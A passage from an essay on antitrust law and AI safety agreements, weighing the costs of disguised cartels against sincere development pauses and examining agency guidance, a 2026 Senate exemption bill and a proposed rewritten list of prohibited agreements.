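How quickly new competitors arrive also affects the harm from both mistakes. If they can catch up with the frontier in a few months, a pause will soon stop having much effect, whether it is a cartel that hurts buyers or a sincere attempt to protect people. If the cost of training keeps them out, a cartel will do more damage and a sincere pause will be worth more. Easterbrook's point about entry is therefore much less useful for judging pauses than for judging exclusive contracts.

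### Reasons to distrust a large estimate

Almost any cartel could claim to prevent a disaster. The pipe makers in *Addyston* could have argued that low prices might lead to a badly made water main, which could cause an epidemic. If the imagined loss is large enough, even a tiny chance of preventing it will outweigh the overcharge.

Courts that accepted such arguments would also encourage more of them. In the example, if the number of disguised cartels rose from 30 to more than 106, banning everything would again do less harm, even though one sincere agreement averts a loss of 1,000. Baker illustrates this problem with parking at fire hydrants. A harsh enough penalty would stop everyone from parking there, so courts would never convict anyone wrongly, but it would also stop a doctor who needed to park there to save a life. Anyone judging a rule has to consider how it changes people's behaviour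 as well as the cases that reach court.

The plaintiffs in *Buist* also warn of catastrophe. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, told Huamani that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between AI companies control its safety. Rowley has an interest in saying so, but an agreement could make things worse if developers treated its minimum standard as an excuse to do no more. A judge who considers whether an agreement might prevent disasters should therefore also consider whether it might cause them.

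Less careful developers could catch up during a pause. Suppose the exceptional agreement averts a loss of 1,000 if everyone stops, but adds a loss of 500 if a less careful developer stays outside it and takes the lead. If there is a 60% chance that a developer does so, the expected benefit of the agreement falls from 1,000 to 100. Banning all the agreements then leads to a loss of 169, while allowing them still leads to a loss of 300.

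Anthropic seems to take this possibility seriously. Its revised safety policy no longer commits it to delay potentially dangerous work on its own if it believes it lacks a significant lead over a competitor, according to a law firm's newsletter (Cravath, 2026). This can also support an agreement among nearly all capable developers, though such a broad agreement would do more damage if it were really a cartel.

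Screening agreements for sincerity might be better than either rule. Suppose screening rejects 80% of the disguised cartels but also 10% of the sincere agreements. Its mistakes would cost 67 in the first case in the table and about 167 in the second, less than either rule costs. If screening itself costs 1 per agreement, the totals rise to 167 and 267. A complete ban would then cost less in the first case, but screening would still cost the least in the second. Screening would also have to check whether an agreement would do any good, since developers can sincerely believe in a pause that does none. How well it worked would depend on safeguards such as outside verification and time limits.

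### Evidence that would improve the estimates

Wright and Mungan acknowledge there is little direct evidence on how much each kind of mistake costs. False positives are especially hard to find because they include practices companies never tried for fear of a lawsuit. For example, Frontier Model Forum members had not discussed how to counter distillation, so nobody can measure what those discussions would have achieved.

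Knowing how often safety agreements turn out to be cartels would help, but court cases are a poor guide because enforcers and plaintiffs look for suspicious agreements. Researchers could instead randomly sample joint ventures that filed notices under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act and see what happened to prices and new products. This would miss secret agreements, but it would show how often openly declared cooperation harms consumers.

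The harm from delay is easier to study. Economists could estimate what customers lost when OpenAI paused training in September 2026, though an 11-day pause by one company may be a poor guide to a longer one by the whole industry. They could also measure how long other developers take to match each leading model, which would roughly indicate how long a disguised cartel could overcharge buyers and how long a sincere pause could keep a dangerous capability out of use.

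To estimate the benefits, outside testers could repeat a failed test after a pause and see whether the new safeguards work. Incident reports could show whether accidents become less common. This evidence would help estimate the reduction in ordinary harms, such as leaked records or hacked computers, but it would not show how much a pause lowers the chance of a catastrophe.

Forecasters could estimate that chance with and without a pause. They would not need to agree on an exact figure, because the choice of rule in the example depends only on whether the exceptional agreement averts a loss of more than 231. If the credible estimates were all well above or all well below that, a legislator could choose a rule. If they ranged from 10 to 10,000, as they easily might, better data on prices and delays would not settle the choice.

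## Exemptions, guidance and a rewritten list of prohibited agreements

*Professional Engineers* leaves judges little room to excuse an agreement because it makes AI safer. Developers who want more freedom to cooperate have to get it from the federal agencies or Congress. The agencies can announce which agreements they won't challenge. Congress can exempt some agreements from antitrust law, or it can order developers to stop, which makes an agreement unnecessary.

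### Business review letters

A company can ask the Justice Department whether it would sue over a planned action. The department answers with a business review letter, which states its present intentions but leaves it free to change its mind. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. The department announced on July 8 that it was restarting its letters, according to *Better to Ask for Permission or Roll the Enforcement Dice?* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

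The essay in Just Security objects that an answer often takes months, too slow to help an engineer who has just found a flaw that other companies' models may share. But the agencies can move faster. In March 2020 they promised to answer urgent questions about the pandemic within a week of receiving the necessary facts, and that July the department cleared six drug companies to exchange information about their capacity to make antibody treatments.

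A letter would suit a planned project such as a shared auditor. It would be less useful for a pause, because it doesn't bind customers or state attorneys general. The four subscribers in *Buist* could have sued even if the department had approved the alleged agreement in writing, and they could have cited the companies' own description of it.

### The withdrawn guidelines

Antitrust agencies use guidelines to tell every company at once how they will assess an agreement. In 2000, the Justice Department and the FTC published guidelines on collaborations between competitors, with "safety zones" for collaborations they would ordinarily not challenge. One zone covered collaborations with no more than 20% of the market. Another covered joint research if at least three independent research efforts remained outside it.

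With five equal frontier developers, any two would have had 40% of the market, too much for the first zone. Their joint research could still have qualified for the second zone because three other developers remained, the same number Bork's merger rule protects. A programme that included all five would have fallen outside both zones, and neither zone covered agreements that are illegal per se.

The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. According to Felstead, they said the guidelines relied on outdated policy statements and did not reflect how the law had developed. Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, voted against the withdrawal. On February 23, 2026, with Ferguson as chairman, the agencies asked the public whether to write new guidelines. They had issued nothing on AI security by early August, and antitrust experts were still asking for guidance in November.

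Several of the comments the agencies received concern AI safety. The Mercatus Center's comment, written by former FTC general counsel Alden Abbott, is the closest to Bork's position because it proposes judging collaborations by their effect on consumer welfare. This approach would protect shared tests and count the loss of innovation against a pause, but it has no obvious way to account for harm to bystanders. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group, also asked for guidance and favours safe harbours, which protect any agreement that meets conditions stated in advance. Safe harbours would provide the predictable rules Bork wanted, as long as the conditions don't depend on having a small market share.

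Felstead wants new guidelines to include safe harbours for safety research and to specify when a pause would be judged under the rule of reason instead of condemned per se. The agencies could promise not to prosecute such a pause, but they could not guarantee how a court would treat it in a private suit.

In April 2014 the antitrust agencies declared that antitrust was not "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing." Companies still had doubts, and 20 months later Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, under which sharing certain information about threats does not violate antitrust law. *Just Security* argues that AI needs the same two steps, agency guidance and then legislation, with less time between them.

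### The July 2026 bill

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, have proposed such a law. They first filed it as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which the *Congressional Record* for July 13, 2026 prints in part. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence legislation earlier in the year. On July 23 Schiff and Banks introduced a separate bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026).

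The bill would let companies share information about six kinds of AI security risk and help each other address them. These risks include the loss of human control, AI help with building weapons, and the theft or copying of a model by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The bill would also let companies agree to delay or limit the development, testing or release of AI, if reducing those risks is their "exclusive purpose" and they notify the Justice Department first.

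The press release *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026) presents the bill as a defence against Chinese espionage and never mentions joint delays. Neither do the supporters it quotes, who include Google, the Heritage Foundation and Gail Slater, the former antitrust chief. Yet the clause on delays departs furthest from Bork, because it would legalize a naked restraint. The clause also became broader in July, since the amendment protected companies that exchanged information to coordinate a delay, while the bill protects the agreement itself.

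Under the bill, the companies would have to prove in court that they acted in good faith and that no more than an insubstantial part of what they did served any purpose other than AI security. The attorney general could get an injunction even against an agreement made in good faith by showing that it was likely to increase AI security risks overall. But a court could not stop an agreement merely because its harm to customers far outweighed the added safety, so the bill in effect replaces Bork's single goal of consumer welfare with AI security.

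The press release also says that the bill explicitly prohibits price fixing, market division and boycotts. In the bill's text, that prohibition applies only to the clause on exchanging information. Price fixing would still fail the exclusive-purpose test, but a boycott might pass it, because developers could describe a joint refusal to supply a competitor as a limit on the "deployment" or "use" of a dangerous model. A small change in wording would fix this.

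Customers might never learn that a delay existed, because the department would have to keep the notice secret. There is a reason for secrecy, since the notice must describe a specific danger. But the bill also sets no time limit, requires no outside check that companies have really stopped, and lets them begin as soon as they have given notice. (It would not rescue the defendants in *Buist*, because it protects only delays that companies reported beforehand.)

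The bill's prospects are uncertain. The Senate sent it to the Judiciary Committee (PolicySoup's bill tracker, *S. 5105 (119th)*, 2026), and a House bill of the same name, with nine sponsors from both parties, went to the House Judiciary Committee (U.S. House, 2026). Bills that haven't passed lapse when a new Congress meets in January. Democrats won both chambers in November, which may help Schiff, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes members who seem more eager to investigate technology companies than to protect them from lawsuits.

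Felstead suggests a narrower exemption. The research-venture law currently excludes limits on output, but Congress could amend it to cover limits with a demonstrable link to reducing a risk. The process would have to be transparent, time-limited and open to review, and it would apply only in response to specific triggers, such as the discovery of a dangerous capability.

In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing law may already leave more room for coordination than the debate suggests. Under the Defense Production Act, for example, the President can invite companies to make a voluntary agreement when conditions may threaten national defence. The attorney general must first find that an agreement less harmful to competition would not achieve the same purpose, and the agreement expires after five years unless the government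 renews it. Companies that follow it have a defence against antitrust suits, including private ones. The government used this power for medical supplies in 2020. An AI pause might also qualify, but the President would have to want one.

### A law that requires the pause

If a statute required developers to stop when a model crossed a stated threshold, the antitrust problem would largely disappear, as Felstead argues. But it matters who sets the threshold. In *Fisher v. Berkeley* (1986), landlords argued that a city's rent control was price fixing. The Supreme Court rejected this because the city had set the rents, so landlords who complied had not agreed to anything. In *Midcal* (1980), the Court had struck down a California scheme in which wine producers chose resale prices and the state enforced them without reviewing whether they were reasonable. A state law that set a fixed limit on AI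 models would resemble Berkeley's rent control, while one that enforced whatever limit the developers chose would be more like the wine scheme. Congress could authorize either, since it can change federal antitrust law.

Bork's rule has nothing to say against a legal requirement of this kind, since he left such choices to legislators.

### The dispute over an exemption

Hanley and Rao call the developers' request for an exemption a ruse, but they do not object to safety talks and propose a way to structure them until Washington provides real leadership. The Trump administration also accepts some cooperation. It dismissed the request for a broad exemption as "moat-digging," but in April it had promised to help companies coordinate against distillation. These positions are consistent if the aim is to keep American developers ahead of Chinese ones.

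However, the two kinds of cooperation are hard to separate. If several American developers have similar models, a Chinese company needs access to only one of them to copy the capability. A developer that first releases its model to a few trusted customers therefore delays copying only if the others do the same, and a promise to do so limits output.

Government testing raises a similar problem. A recent executive order asks developers to give the government 30 days with a new model before release. Even if several developers are willing to give 90 days, each may refuse to do so alone because it would lose 60 days to its competitors. They could solve this by agreeing that each will give 90 days, but under Bork's rule that agreement is probably a naked restraint.

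In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether cooperation to slow AI needs special protection. Most opposed an exemption, and the most common answer was that guidance would help. One expert warned of "industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications." Another wanted direct regulation of AI instead, because developers have shown they won't put safety first on their own.

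The survey is weaker evidence than it looks because the Chamber chose the experts and published no count of their answers. Its question also offered "an exemption or guidance" as a single option, so anyone who wanted only one of these had to explain. The experts' reasons are more useful. One preferred guidance because agencies can easily change or withdraw it when technology changes. That is a fair point against a statute, but the agencies had withdrawn guidance in 2024 without replacing it, and a company is unlikely to base a long safety programme on guidance that may last only until the next election.

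### A rewritten list

None of these proposals rewrites Bork's list. The list below is an original construction, offered as a test of whether a few fixed rules could handle AI safety better than his. It applies only to agreements that developers defend on safety grounds or that change how safe their products are. Existing law would still cover ordinary cartels, mergers and predation. The list bans:

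1. agreements between competitors on prices, customers or wages, even if they present them as safety measures
2. agreements to make a product on sale less safe, or to conceal a danger from the people it threatens
3. standards and access rules that shut out a competitor without a safety reason

Pacing agreements are also illegal unless they meet four conditions:

- Public. The developers publish the terms, though they may withhold technical details that would help an attacker.
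- Time-limited. The agreement ends after six months unless they renew it openly.
- Independently verified. Someone the developers do not control checks that all of them are complying.
- Open to government objection. They give notice 30 days ahead, except in an emergency, and the government can ask a court to stop them.

Everything else within the list's scope is lawful.

The notice works like the one companies already give before a large merger. The time limit caps the loss from a mistake. In the earlier example, the developers' agreement not to improve their product cost buyers 550. If that is the loss for one year, a six-month pause costs buyers 275 before anyone has to justify continuing it. The July bill meets only the last condition, and only partly, because the government could not object on the ground that customers lose too much.

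| Agreement | Bork's rule | Rewritten list |
|---|---|---|
| Joint evaluation suite | Lawful | Lawful |
| Shared incident reports | Lawful if only technical | Lawful, even with release dates |
| Pause after a failed evaluation | Illegal unless ancillary | Lawful if it meets the four conditions |
| Ceiling on capability | Illegal | Lawful if it meets the four conditions |
| Exclusive cloud or model-access deal | Lawful unless predatory | Not covered |
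| Shared outside auditor | Lawful if it only inspects | Lawful if it may disclose dangers |
| Secret agreement to drop a safeguard | Illegal | Illegal |
| Joint refusal to supply a rival | Illegal | Illegal unless there is a safety reason |
| Agreement to keep a costly safeguard | Illegal unless ancillary | Lawful |
| Contract that suppresses a tester's results | Lawful | Illegal |

The last two show the list's purpose most clearly because the list reverses Bork's result on both, though neither is among the eight sample agreements. A developer could still delay publishing a bad test result while it fixed the fault.

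Neither sample pacing agreement would pass as written, because neither has an end date or an outside check. Developers could easily add these, and the list would then treat the pause and the ceiling alike, even though the pause responds to a failed test and the ceiling may not respond to anything. Requiring an outside tester to confirm a danger first would allow the pause but not the ceiling. Whether to add that requirement depends on how much one trusts the tests, and people who think tests will miss the worst dangers would reject it.

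The list does worse than Bork's rule in two places. It doesn't cover release dates, so developers could trade them inside incident reports and slow down without promising anything. Treating an exchange of release dates as a pacing agreement would solve this. The joint refusal to supply is a harder problem, because the developers in the sample cite the competitor's poor safety record. A court would have to ask whether they hold themselves to the same standard and whether the competitor can get its supply back by fixing the fault. Under Bork's rule, the court wouldn't need to ask these questions, because the refusal is banned outright.

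### Objections to the list

The most immediate problem is that the list's wording is vague. A simple ban on agreements to lower safety would have caught OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025, when they relaxed some safeguards so that they could test each other's models. The words "on sale" are meant to prevent that, but they do not settle whether two developers may agree to retire a filter that blocks many harmless medical questions and stops few attacks. "Concealment" is also vague, because almost every testing contract keeps something confidential. Bork's own list depends on the vague words "ancillary" and "deliberate," but judges have more than a century of cases on ancillary restraints and almost none on what makes an AI model less safe. The first companies to rely on the new list would therefore bear the cost of finding out what it means.

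Officials could also misuse the government's right to object. Those who want faster AI could oppose every pause, and those close to the leading developers could approve a cartel. The Justice Department's investigation of the carmakers' deal with California shows that this is a practical worry. Companies might also capture the outside verifier if they pay it and can replace it. Publishing the terms helps, because customers and competitors can see what officials have allowed. Congress could also let customers ask a court to end an agreement, without letting them claim triple damages for the time it was in force. A sincere pause would still risk some litigation, but far less than it does now.

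A defender of Bork would object most strongly that the list has no single, measurable goal. In the earlier example, an agreement to keep a safeguard leaves society 337.5 better off if the safeguard prevents 10 of harm per unit, but 182.5 worse off if it prevents only 2. The list allows the agreement in both cases, even though it is harmful in the second. Bork's rule bans it in both and so blocks a beneficial agreement in the first, but his test at least gives people a common measure for arguing about which rules to change. The list could adopt total surplus minus external harm as its own measure. Economists could estimate this roughly for leaked records or hacked hospitals but not for a catastrophe, so people who disagreed about the danger of one would disagree about the list.

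Courts could not adopt the list, because it permits some naked restraints for safety, which *Professional Engineers* forbids. The agencies could use it to decide whom to sue, but private plaintiffs would ignore it. Only Congress could make it law.
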